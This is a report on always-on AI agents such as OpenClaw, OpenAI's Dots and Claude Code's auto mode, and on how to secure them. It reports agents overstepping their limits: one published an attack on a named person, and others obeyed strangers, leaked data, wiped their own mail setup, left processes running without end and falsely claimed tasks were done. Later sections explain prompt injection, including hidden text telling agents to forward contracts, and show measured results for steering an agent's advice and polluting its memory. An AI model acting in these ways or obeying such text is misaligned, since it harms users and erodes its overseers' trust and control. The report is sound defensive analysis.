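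Who decided to publish the attack is still disputed. Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The unbroken activity, the speed of the research and the invented details in the post support the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous and had a motive to play down their role, the SOUL.md may not be genuine, and no outsider has seen the agent's logs. A person could also have sent the agent instructions at any time during the 59 hours. 404 Media calls Rathbun an "alleged" agent and warns that people have passed off human activity as impressive AI behaviour before, notably on Moltbook.

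Regular activity shows that software was running, but not who chose its target, so Shambaugh's 75% is only a reasonable guess. If the operator's account is true, the agent had a standing instruction to respond in public without asking. An agent should need approval to publish a post about a named person, but the operator had removed that requirement to save a few minutes a day.

### The Agents of Chaos study

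The two incidents involved one agent each, but Shapira and colleagues studied six OpenClaw agents together in a laboratory. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory files and unrestricted shell access. The agents exchanged messages with people and each other on Discord, a chat service. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

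The study reports eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted. The researchers looked for examples of failure, since one is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and did not estimate how often agents fail. The agents also had far more freedom than a cautious user would give them, so the results are best read as a list of things that can go wrong.

Many failures came from obeying the wrong person. Each agent had an owner, but the agents also carried out most harmless-looking requests from other people. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal an identity number from an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents have no reliable picture of whom they serve and who else their actions might affect, and tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent.

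In other cases, an agent did something far more drastic than the request called for. Someone who wasn't its owner asked an agent to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it asked that same person for confirmation and then wiped its own mail setup. It reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. Such false reports recurred in the study. They are especially dangerous when an agent works alone, because its owner may have no other record of what happened.

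Agents also started work that had no end. One agent, asked to monitor a file, created two background programs that would run forever and announced that setup was complete. Two agents told to respond to each other kept talking for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. OpenClaw estimates that a single heartbeat with a full history uses more than that, so an ordinary heartbeat setting may waste more tokens than this deliberate test did.

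The agents resisted some attempts. They refused to forge the sender of an email or to alter stored messages, and one warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests. Two agents also rejected a false claim that someone had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking whoever controlled the account in question, and an impostor would also have claimed to be the owner.

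The study provides less evidence about initiative than its title might suggest, because people started most of the actions. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run. An upgrade on 10 February fixed some of these failures, but the agents still rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal unless someone spelled out how. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how often the agents asked for detailed instructions instead. An agent can evidently be too passive in pursuing its owner's goals and still be too obliging towards strangers.

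### Fixes, and the case for an agent that users run

The developers have since given users more control over background work. By July 2026, the heartbeat documentation included isolated sessions, active hours, separate intervals for each task and a time limit, normally ten minutes at most. It still describes a broader standard message that encouraged the agent to consider outstanding tasks and occasionally ask whether its user needed anything, though the developers seem to have narrowed this message to the checklist. OpenClaw's more recent *Automations* documentation covers moving heartbeat checks to ordinary scheduled jobs, so the heartbeat may become less important.

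These settings limit when the agent wakes up, what it reads and how long it runs. They would not have saved Yue's emails, because they don't limit what the agent can delete. Users can set that kind of limit outside OpenClaw by giving the agent its own machine and accounts, or read-only access to a calendar or mailbox. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* recommends fixed permission checks on every tool call.

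OpenClaw's developers promote its independence. It has no paid tier, belongs to no AI laboratory, and by default collects no usage data apart from a version check that users can turn off. Users can switch models without losing their agent's memory, and can run a small model on their own machine for private matters. OpenClaw's openness has also helped outsiders find faults. Shapira and colleagues could set up six agents as they liked, and other researchers could check the code to see whether anything enforced SOUL.md.

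But much of OpenClaw's appeal comes from its broad access, and its users have to set the limits themselves, often without the experience to do it well. Dania Durnas of the security company Aikido, whom Shambaugh quotes, thinks making OpenClaw fully safe is a lost cause because it is useful only when it is dangerous. She overstates this, since an agent that reads mail and warns its user is useful without any power to delete.

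Running an agent independently also removes some outside checks. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh could only ask an anonymous person to shut it down. He wants rules that would let people identify an AI agent and trace it to an operator who is liable for what it does.

Access to an agent's files helps the owner only if the owner checks them. Rathbun's operator had full access to SOUL.md but couldn't say when its most combative lines had appeared. If the agent's files are in Git and the agent commits under its own name, the owner can trace such edits and undo them.

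## OpenAI's Dots: background research that can only read

OpenClaw's users have to set most of its limits themselves, but OpenAI built a limit that users can't lift into Dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September 2026. When a Dot has no request to work on, it can look through the user's connected accounts and take notes, but it can't send or change anything.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* advertises "always-on agents built to handle everything". The agents stumbled a few times in live demonstrations at the launch, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*.

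### An agent with its own computer

A Dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and works on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in OpenAI's cloud. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* explains that the user's own computer stays separate unless the user explicitly lets the Dot work on it. A Dot can therefore keep working after the user closes the laptop, and without that permission, a badly written script can't wipe the laptop's disk.

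The user's accounts don't have this protection. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and a plugin that edits a calendar edits the real one. The Dot also has its own browser, where it can sign in with saved passwords. The model never sees these passwords, so it can't repeat them in a message. But once signed in, the Dot may be able to do whatever the account allows.

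For larger jobs, a Dot can use Codex and ChatGPT Work. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* gives the example of a sales proposal that the Dot updates when the customer's needs change, along with a working demo for the user to review. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that conversations with a Dot don't count against usage limits, but tasks it runs through Codex or ChatGPT Work do.

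An OpenClaw user pays for every heartbeat, even if it finds nothing. OpenAI seems to absorb this cost for Dots since, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*, only work toward a set goal uses up the allowance. That gives OpenAI a financial reason to limit a Dot's background reading.

Users can reach the same Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it carries context from one to another. A hotel manager could ask for a comparison of laundry prices in ChatGPT and change the request from Slack an hour later without explaining it again. The Dot also posts the results of scheduled jobs, and anything it raises unprompted, in the same conversation. The manager doesn't have to check several places, but an overnight warning about a booking could appear next to a half-finished discussion of the breakfast menu.

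### Reading and private notes

OpenAI calls a Dot's unprompted work "proactive research". According to the help page quoted by Search Engine Journal, the Dot may read permitted connected sources and save private notes during this work. Its research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Neither the user's rules nor the Dot itself can override these restrictions.

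The read-only restriction seems to apply to the tools, which would make it much stronger than an instruction. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had an instruction to wait for her approval, but compaction apparently removed it. If a Dot's research tools have no function for deleting an email, compaction can't remove that limit, and it holds even when the model misjudges what the user wants.

A scheduled check runs with the Dot's ordinary permissions. If the manager asks for a report on her calendar every morning, she has chosen the task and the time. During proactive research, the Dot looks on its own for something that might be useful. The user has authorized much less in that case, so it makes sense to give an agent fewer powers when it chooses its own task.

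This protection has an important gap, because the help page rules out only *direct* action by the research tools. Any action the Dot takes after finding something falls under its usual safety checks and permission rules. Suppose the manager has allowed her Dot to move internal meetings without asking, and overnight it reads that her flight will land late. The research tools can't move her meetings, but the published rules don't clearly prevent the Dot from moving them in a follow-up step, under the permission she has already given. Digital Trends describes the read-only connections as preventing a Dot from acting without the user's permission, which is accurate only if a standing permission counts.

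OpenAI may need this gap to make the product it wants. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, says that users will feel the real value of Dots when one delivers finished work before they think to ask for it. An agent that could only ever read and take notes could warn users about a problem but couldn't finish much work for them.

The ban on using a browser also limits what a Dot can find during background research. It can get a supplier's prices through a connected account, but it can't open the supplier's website and sign in. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, suggests having a Dot look for apartments across several websites. That search probably has to run as an assigned or scheduled task.

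Read-only research can still do harm. A Dot may read private correspondence that the user had forgotten was in a connected account, and a hostile email may influence what the Dot does later, as the next section describes. The research can also lead to unwanted messages.

### An unsent invoice, from reading to approval

One of OpenAI's examples is a Dot that notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval. Suppose a walking club stayed at the hotel for two nights in October, and the manager forgot to bill the club €2,340.

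During proactive research, the Dot reads the booking record, which shows that the club agreed to pay by invoice and has now left. It then searches the manager's sent mail and finds no invoice to the club. It saves a private note of the dates, the amount and the fact that it found no invoice. So far, it has changed nothing in the hotel's records.

The Dot now has to decide whether the finding is worth a message. This one probably is, because it concerns a specific sum and the manager can act on it. The Dot tells her in their conversation that the club may not have received an invoice. She might ask it to prepare one, or her rules might already allow the Dot to prepare invoices as long as it doesn't send them.

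The Dot needs more than its research tools to prepare the invoice. It can fill in the hotel's template on its cloud computer or hand the job to ChatGPT Work. It then shows the finished invoice to the manager, who checks the amount and the recipient. If sending requires approval, the invoice goes out only after she agrees. She can check on the work later in the activity list, which shows whether it is in progress, scheduled or completed.

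The read-only stage is useful here because the Dot's evidence is incomplete. The manager may have handed the club's treasurer a paper invoice, or agreed by phone to add the amount to the next bill. Neither would appear in her sent mail. If the Dot acted on its own conclusion, it would bill the club twice. Asking first lets the manager dismiss the suggestion in a few seconds.

Her approval is a weaker check on the amount. If the booking record lists a charge for two nights but one guest stayed three, the invoice will still look reasonable. The Dot would help her more by showing the booking record alongside the invoice than by asking twice whether she is sure.

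In a similar example from the December announcement, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling a Dot to verify that something has happened before reporting it as done, because finding a refund policy, submitting a request and receiving the money are different outcomes. If the Dot reports a refund when it has only filled in the form, the user may stop checking for the money.

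### Rules for acting

Custom Rules control what a Dot may do outside proactive research. The user can specify which actions it may take on its own, which need approval and which it must never take. The hotel manager might choose the following rules.

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a guest | Allowed | She can discard a bad draft |
| Prepare an invoice | Allowed | Nobody outside the hotel sees it |
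| Send an invoice or reply | Needs approval | She can't take it back |
| Change a guest's booking | Needs approval | The guest may have made other plans around it |
| Pay a supplier | Blocked | The bookkeeper already does this |

OpenAI requires explicit consent for some actions, including changing passwords and permanently deleting data. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, its payment feature, need approval and biometric verification, such as a fingerprint. A Dot can also make approved purchases with payment details saved on a merchant's website, so Tom's Guide advises setting one rule for all spending.

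OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a Dot acts. Safeguards are also supposed to pause or stop the work if they detect malicious instructions or behaviour. In a company, administrators can separately turn off the Dot's cloud browser, its cloud computer and that computer's network access.

These safeguards might not have protected Yue's inbox. She had assigned the task herself, so a read-only limit on proactive research wouldn't have applied. The consent requirement would have stopped permanent deletion, but moving 200 emails to a recoverable trash folder might not count as permanent, and archiving them certainly wouldn't. A user who wants to prevent those actions has to make a rule against them.

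Users also have to check what they have already connected, because Dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex share plugin permissions. If the manager connected her personal mailbox to ChatGPT last year to find a flight confirmation, her Dot may now be able to search that mailbox for ways to help.

### What an instruction can add

Tom's Guide suggests seven plain-language rules that users can give their Dots. The rules are more precise than a general setting can be. One forbids the Dot to send an email until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients, and approval of one message doesn't cover the next. Another requires it to ask before it deletes files, cancels a service or changes a reservation, and to explain whether the user could reverse the action.

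A Dot follows several rules about when to speak. A user might want to hear about a lower laptop price only if it has dropped by at least 20%, or about a subscription renewal at least seven days before the charge. Routine news can wait for a daily summary. Setting such a rule is much easier than choosing the utilities in Horvitz's rule, because the user makes one concrete decision about one kind of message. Software can also check for a 20% price drop with simple arithmetic, whereas a model has to judge what "important" means.

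But such rules may be only advice to the model, like the instruction files of coding agents. Tom's Guide therefore recommends disconnecting any app the user doesn't want a Dot to use.

Stopping a Dot can also take several steps. Users can pause it from its profile, but they may have to separately stop each scheduled task and any work it has delegated to ChatGPT Work or Codex. A manager who notices a mistake in a delegated job could pause her Dot without realizing that the job is still running. In Claude Code, stopping the main agent also stops its subagents. OpenAI could fix this problem by adding one control that stops everything the Dot has started.

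### Memories that users can't inspect

During proactive research, a Dot can write only private notes. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories. They could disconnect an app to prevent further access, but the Dot kept what it had already saved from that app. Resetting the Dot deleted its memories, conversations and scheduled tasks.

Suppose the manager disconnects her personal mailbox after the Dot mentions a medical appointment. The Dot can no longer read new messages there, but it may still have saved the appointment, the clinic's name and other details. To be sure of removing all this, she has to reset the Dot, which also deletes its notes on tour operators and suppliers. She then has to set up the morning report again.

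Mistaken memories cause the same problem. If a Dot saves ten notes a day and gets one in a hundred wrong, it will have about 36 wrong notes among 3,650 after a year. The manager can correct a mistake in conversation if the Dot mentions it, but she can't look through the notes to find the others or check that the Dot has replaced the one she corrected. Resetting the Dot would erase about a hundred correct notes for each wrong one.

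OpenClaw is better in this respect because its memory is stored in text files that the user can open and change. A hosted service could list each note with its source and a button to delete it. When the user disconnects an app, the service could offer to delete everything that came from that app. Notes that combine several sources would be harder to handle. For example, a note that the walking club has not paid might draw on both the hotel's bookings and the manager's personal mail.

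OpenAI has expanded access to Dots faster than users' control over what Dots remember. At launch, Dots were available to Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to Business Premium users. Enterprise customers could try a beta that was off by default. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to the European markets it had left out, and turned them on by default for Enterprise. After that expansion, Tom's Guide reported that users still couldn't delete individual memories.

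### Staying within scope

A permission rule can control whether a Dot may buy something, but it doesn't fully define what the user has authorized. Tom's Guide gives the example of a $100 budget for a coffee maker. A Dot that buys one for $90 has stayed within the budget but may have exceeded its scope, because a spending limit doesn't authorize a purchase. Testing an agent only for overspending would miss this mistake.

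An agent can exceed its scope even if it only reads. If a user asks for a dinner recipe, a Dot might start to monitor their eating habits and look for savings in the grocery budget. The Dot would change nothing, but the user never agreed to this use of their data. A read-only limit can't prevent this because it doesn't restrict the purposes for which the Dot reads data. Tom's Guide therefore suggests a rule against turning a one-time request into ongoing monitoring.

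The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more powerful version of the model that runs them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the newer model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in OpenAI's own tests. Business Standard adds that OpenAI found it highly willing to mislead users about its actions.

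These results don't show how often a Dot oversteps, because Dots run on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. They do suggest which safeguards would still work if OpenAI gave Dots a less reliable model. The read-only limit should hold, since it doesn't depend on the model's honesty. The manager's approval is more vulnerable, because the model could tell her that it will send an invoice to the walking club but address it to someone else. The approval screen should therefore take the recipient, amount and attachment from the action itself, and show the model's explanation separately.

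Misleading reports about what an agent has done, like those from the OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, would be harder to catch. The activity list helps if the harness fills it in from completed tool calls. If the model marks items as completed itself, the list may contain the same false claims as its messages.

### Muse and other competitors

OpenAI launched Dots under pressure from Meta's Muse, a personal agent with a similarly cartoonish style. Muse topped the free-app charts in the United States and Canada, and the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot also compete for some of the same users.

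Downloads measure interest in an agent but don't show what it does with people's accounts after a month. The limits on its unprompted work are better evidence of that, and they vary considerably among the agents in the preceding sections.

| Agent | What it can do without a new request | Main limit on its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, during proactive research | Read permitted sources and save private notes | Research tools can't act directly, and users can't change this |
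| Claude Duet | Check accounts and raise matters that need attention | Users approve each purchase, and an automated reviewer approves other actions |
| LangChain's email assistant | Sort new mail and draft replies | Users approve each email and calendar event |
| OpenClaw's heartbeat | Use the tools and accounts it has | Users decide what access to give it |

LangChain's assistant is closest to Dots, because it also separates preparation from actions that affect other people. But it works only on email and calendars, so its developers could list the risky actions in advance. OpenAI can't easily do that for 4,000 apps. An action called "update" might correct a spelling mistake in one app and cancel a guest's reservation in another. Because OpenAI bans all changes during proactive research, it doesn't have to separate safe changes from risky ones at that stage, but once the Dot takes a follow-up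 action, somebody has to decide which updates need approval.

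## Prompt injection against agents that read unprompted

A Dot that reads a hostile email during background research can't forward the hotel's contracts, but it can still give the manager bad advice. Suppose a laundry firm emails the hotel a quote for next year and hides a prompt injection in it, using white text on a white background. The hidden text instructs AI agents to forward the hotel's current laundry contract to an outside address and to recommend this firm.

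If the manager had asked an agent to move Tuesday's call, forwarding a contract would clearly be unrelated to her request. Software or a second model could compare each step with the request and stop those that don't fit. An agent that searches the inbox for useful things to do has no such request to compare its steps with. It is supposed to find tasks in the mail, so an attacker's task can look as legitimate as a guest's.

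The attacker also doesn't have to wait until the manager asks about laundry, because the agent reads everything. If the agent then suggests changing laundries, the suggestion looks like the agent's own idea, and she may never open the email that prompted it.

### How a provider can steer an agent's advice

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a company can push its own product through somebody else's agent. In its account of proactive help, the agent first decides whether to intervene, then fetches relevant information about the user and makes a proposal. The proposal contains a recommended choice, a reason it suits this user and sometimes an offer of further help, such as a checklist.

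The attacker in the study is a provider that sells one of the options. It controls only the text the agent reads about the provider's product. It can't see the user's data, change the published facts about any product or give the agent new permissions. It doesn't need to know the user, because its text steers the proposal in general terms and the agent supplies the personal reasons from private data it is allowed to read.

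In each trial, a simulated user delegated a choice among three options, such as grocery memberships. Wang and colleagues ran the trials in three systems: PARE, the simulated phone that Nathani and colleagues built; TGL, which first decides from the user's activity whether to wake the assistant; and ProPerSim, which retrieves memories of the user. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models took turns simulating the user.

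| System | Agent recommends the provider's product, neutral text | The same, with injection | User chooses the product, neutral text | The same, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% |

In some trials, the provider's product was worse and more expensive than its rivals. No simulated user chose it when the text was neutral, but between 12.5% and 89.6% did with the injection, depending on the system and the model that played the user. Every product met the user's basic requirements, so the study doesn't show that an agent can sell people something they can't use.

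Much of the injection's effect came from the personal reasons the agent gave. The knowledge of the user that makes an agent helpful also makes the provider's pitch convincing. In PARE, with GPT-5 as both assistant and user, an injection that only kept the agent focused on the product raised the share of users who chose it from 11.8% to 43.8%. When the injection also had the agent connect the product to the user's circumstances, the share rose to 79.9%. Making proposals longer hardly helped. When Wang and colleagues replayed 43 cases, users accepted 56% of the original impersonal proposals and 60% of versions twice as long, but 91% of shorter ones that correctly matched the user's needs.

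The steering can also continue after the user refuses. In one conversation, a software vendor wanted to publish a sentence of thanks that the user had sent privately to its support team, and the user declined. The assistant drafted a refusal when there was no injection, but with the injection it first argued that the vendor could leave out the user's employer and asked the user to reconsider. This user still declined. Across 25 such tasks with GPT-5 as both assistant and user, the injection raised the share of users who fully agreed from 8% to 24%, but with Gemini 3 Pro as the user, the share fell from 4% to zero.

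All these users were simulated, and in the main trials they had already delegated a decision, so the study provides little evidence about whether hostile text can make an agent speak up when it should stay silent. Wang and colleagues also tested no defences. Asking for the user's approval would not have been enough, because the users in these trials did approve.

### Fixing the plan before reading

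Most research on defences deals with the email's other aim, getting the contract forwarded. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with current kinds of model, so they propose six designs that restrict the agent. Their principle is that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it.

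Suppose the manager has given her agent a standing instruction to compare new supplier quotes with current contracts every morning and email the bookkeeper a summary. In the plan-then-execute design, the agent turns this into a fixed list of steps before it opens any mail. The laundry's email can't add a step that forwards the contract or change the bookkeeper's address, but it can still influence the summary's content. If the task were to reply to the laundry, the hidden text could also make the agent hide contract terms in the reply, for instance in invisible characters.

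Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from this design, since the right sequence of actions should rarely depend on what an outsider writes. That holds for work the user assigns, but a proactive agent often has to read before it knows what is worth doing. When a tour group writes that it will arrive a day early, for example, the useful next step depends entirely on the message.

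A developer could prepare for this by including a branch for changed arrival dates in the plan, but a forged email from the tour group could then send the agent down that branch and move a real booking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to click on the advertisement.

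### Keeping the email away from the model that acts

In the dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads the laundry's email, while a privileged model plans and calls tools without ever seeing the email. When the privileged model needs the price per kilo, it gets a placeholder, and ordinary software inserts the real figure when the agent sends the summary.

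How much protection this gives depends on what the quarantined model is allowed to return. If the software accepts only a number, the hidden text can at worst produce a wrong price. If it accepts free text, the summary may still recommend the wrong laundry or carry a new injection aimed at the bookkeeper's agent. In a variant of this design, a separate quarantined model reads each quote, so one firm's email can't change how the agent treats the other firms.

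### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines these ideas. The privileged model writes its plan as a Python program, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, the software checks the values against security rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule against emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorized to read it.

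With such a rule, the software would block any reply to the laundry that drew on the hotel's current contract, however innocent the wording. A sandbox that allows email offers less protection, because a plausible message can still carry the data out, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. But the rule would not block a biased summary, because the bookkeeper is allowed to read it.

Tracking can also miss indirect influence. Suppose the program sends the summary to the owner if the email mentions a price rise, and otherwise to the bookkeeper. The email then affects who gets the summary, but the program copies nothing from it into the address, so CaMeL's software may still label the address as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified this gap, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge it.

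Fides, a similar system, labels data by confidentiality and integrity, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program, but it doesn't see what the tools return. Foerster and colleagues note that both CaMeL and Fides have trouble when the untrusted data specifies which actions are needed. This is normally the case for an agent that looks for work in an inbox.

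### Separating private data, outside text and outward action

A cruder rule, which requires no tracking, forbids any single run from combining private data, text from outsiders and the ability to act on the outside world. The hotel could split the laundry work into runs that each have only two of these.

| The run has | What it can do about the laundry | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and outside text | Compare the quote with the current contract and tell the manager | Biased advice, false notes |
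| Outside text and outward action | Ask the firm how often it delivers | A foolish reply, but with no secrets in it |
| Private data and outward action | Send the current contract to the bookkeeper | Nothing from this email, unless another run passes it on |

The exception in the last row is the weak point, because if the first run writes a note and the third run treats it as an instruction, the two runs together have everything the rule is meant to keep apart.

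Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with three agents that CaMeL protected individually. One agent queried a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary on Slack, but the database contained an injection. The first two agents safely treated the injection as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

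Multi-CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection, has agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. Its software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The same precaution would make sense for notes that an agent passes from one run to another.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL affect performance on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. With CaMeL in each agent, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

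Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is incomplete, but a CaMeL agent can only follow a path it wrote in advance. In some runs, a subagent that couldn't find the requested data returned figures for a different machine or period, and the program used them.

The researchers measured the benefit by running 949 attacks against each model in each setup, on a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

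| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even for the strongest models, stopping so few attacks may justify 13 points of lost work, because an agent that reads every email gives attackers as many attempts as they like. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds would be 78%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapt to a model's defences have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. Their tests used CaMeL without any rules about private data. Such rules might prevent further leaks but also block more legitimate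 work.

The loss in performance is greater for agents that work through a screen. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for tasks where the agent could call tools directly. This is another reason to use connectors where they exist.

### What a read-only limit leaves open

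A read-only limit leaves the agent more flexible, because it can still change its plan after each thing it reads. The limit prevents the laundry's email from making the agent forward the contract, delete a rival's quote or change a booking.

The limit has to cover web requests too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe attacks that put private data into the address of an image, so that just displaying the image sends the data to the attacker. So an agent that can open any web address is not fully read-only. Dots' research tools can't control a browser, which removes one way to leak data.

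An attacker can bias an agent's advice without making it take a forbidden action. A read-only agent could recommend the new laundry and cite the manager's own complaints about the current one, and she would then sign the contract herself. The attack rates above don't measure this, because they record whether an agent carried out an attacker's instructions, not whether its advice was fair. The agent could reduce the risk by comparing only prices and delivery days extracted by a quarantined model, and by telling the manager that the idea came from the firm's own email. Limiting the comparison in this way would be harder for a choice that depends on descriptions, such as which band to hire for a wedding.

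False notes in an agent's memory can do damage long after the agent saves them. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* describes experiments in which OpenClaw agents read planted false claims on a copy of Moltbook during heartbeats. The posts contained no hidden commands. Some recommended a software version with a known security flaw. In the tests of long-term memory, each post appeared to come from a moderator, and every comment agreed with it.

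When the user didn't ask the agents to save anything, they saved none of the claims to long-term memory. They saved 27% after a casual request to jot down anything interesting, and 91% after an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings. In a new session after that explicit request, the agents acted on the false claim in 76% of cases, or 42% if they could search the web. By then a note may no longer show where the claim came from, so the claim looks like something the agent already knows.

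The experiment used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so its percentages don't apply to Dots. But a Dot saves notes as part of its background research, without being asked. If the laundry's email falsely claims that the hotel's current supplier is about to close, a Dot could record the claim in October, when it has read-only access. In January it might use the note in a task where it's allowed to send email.

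Companies already try to influence agents' memories. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites with hidden instructions meant to plant lasting promotional messages in the memory of the user's assistant. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that dozens of companies use such buttons. The buttons work only if somebody clicks them, but an agent that reads unprompted may take in similar text without any action by the user.

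A harness could limit the damage by labelling each note with its source and keeping that label when a later run uses the note. If the Dot then proposed to cancel the current laundry contract in January, the manager would see that the only evidence of the closure was an email from a competitor.

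## Claude Code's auto mode: automated review in place of constant approval

Seeing that a suggestion to cancel the laundry contract rests on a competitor's email can help the hotel manager make a better decision, but only if she reads the request before approving it. People who have to approve every step soon approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of its permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

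Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan describes a whole job in ordinary language and appears once, whereas permission prompts can appear dozens of times a day. Most permission prompts show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. The prompt doesn't show the script's contents, so the user can't make an informed choice.

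Security researchers call the result approval fatigue. Many users respond by switching the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may also reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust.

Anthropic tested people's attention by having 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product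 change. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little to lose at the start.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users seem to give agents more freedom but interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

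Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. The study can't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

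The rise in interruptions may have other causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and Claude Code's default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each action. The study also didn't measure how much harm the interruptions prevented. Nearly all the sessions involved programming, which is easier to supervise in this way than most other work.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require human approval of every action. It argues that such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should focus on whether someone can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic benefits commercially from this position, though the 97% approval rate supports it. But the manager can't intervene if the agent works while she is asleep.

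### What the classifier checks

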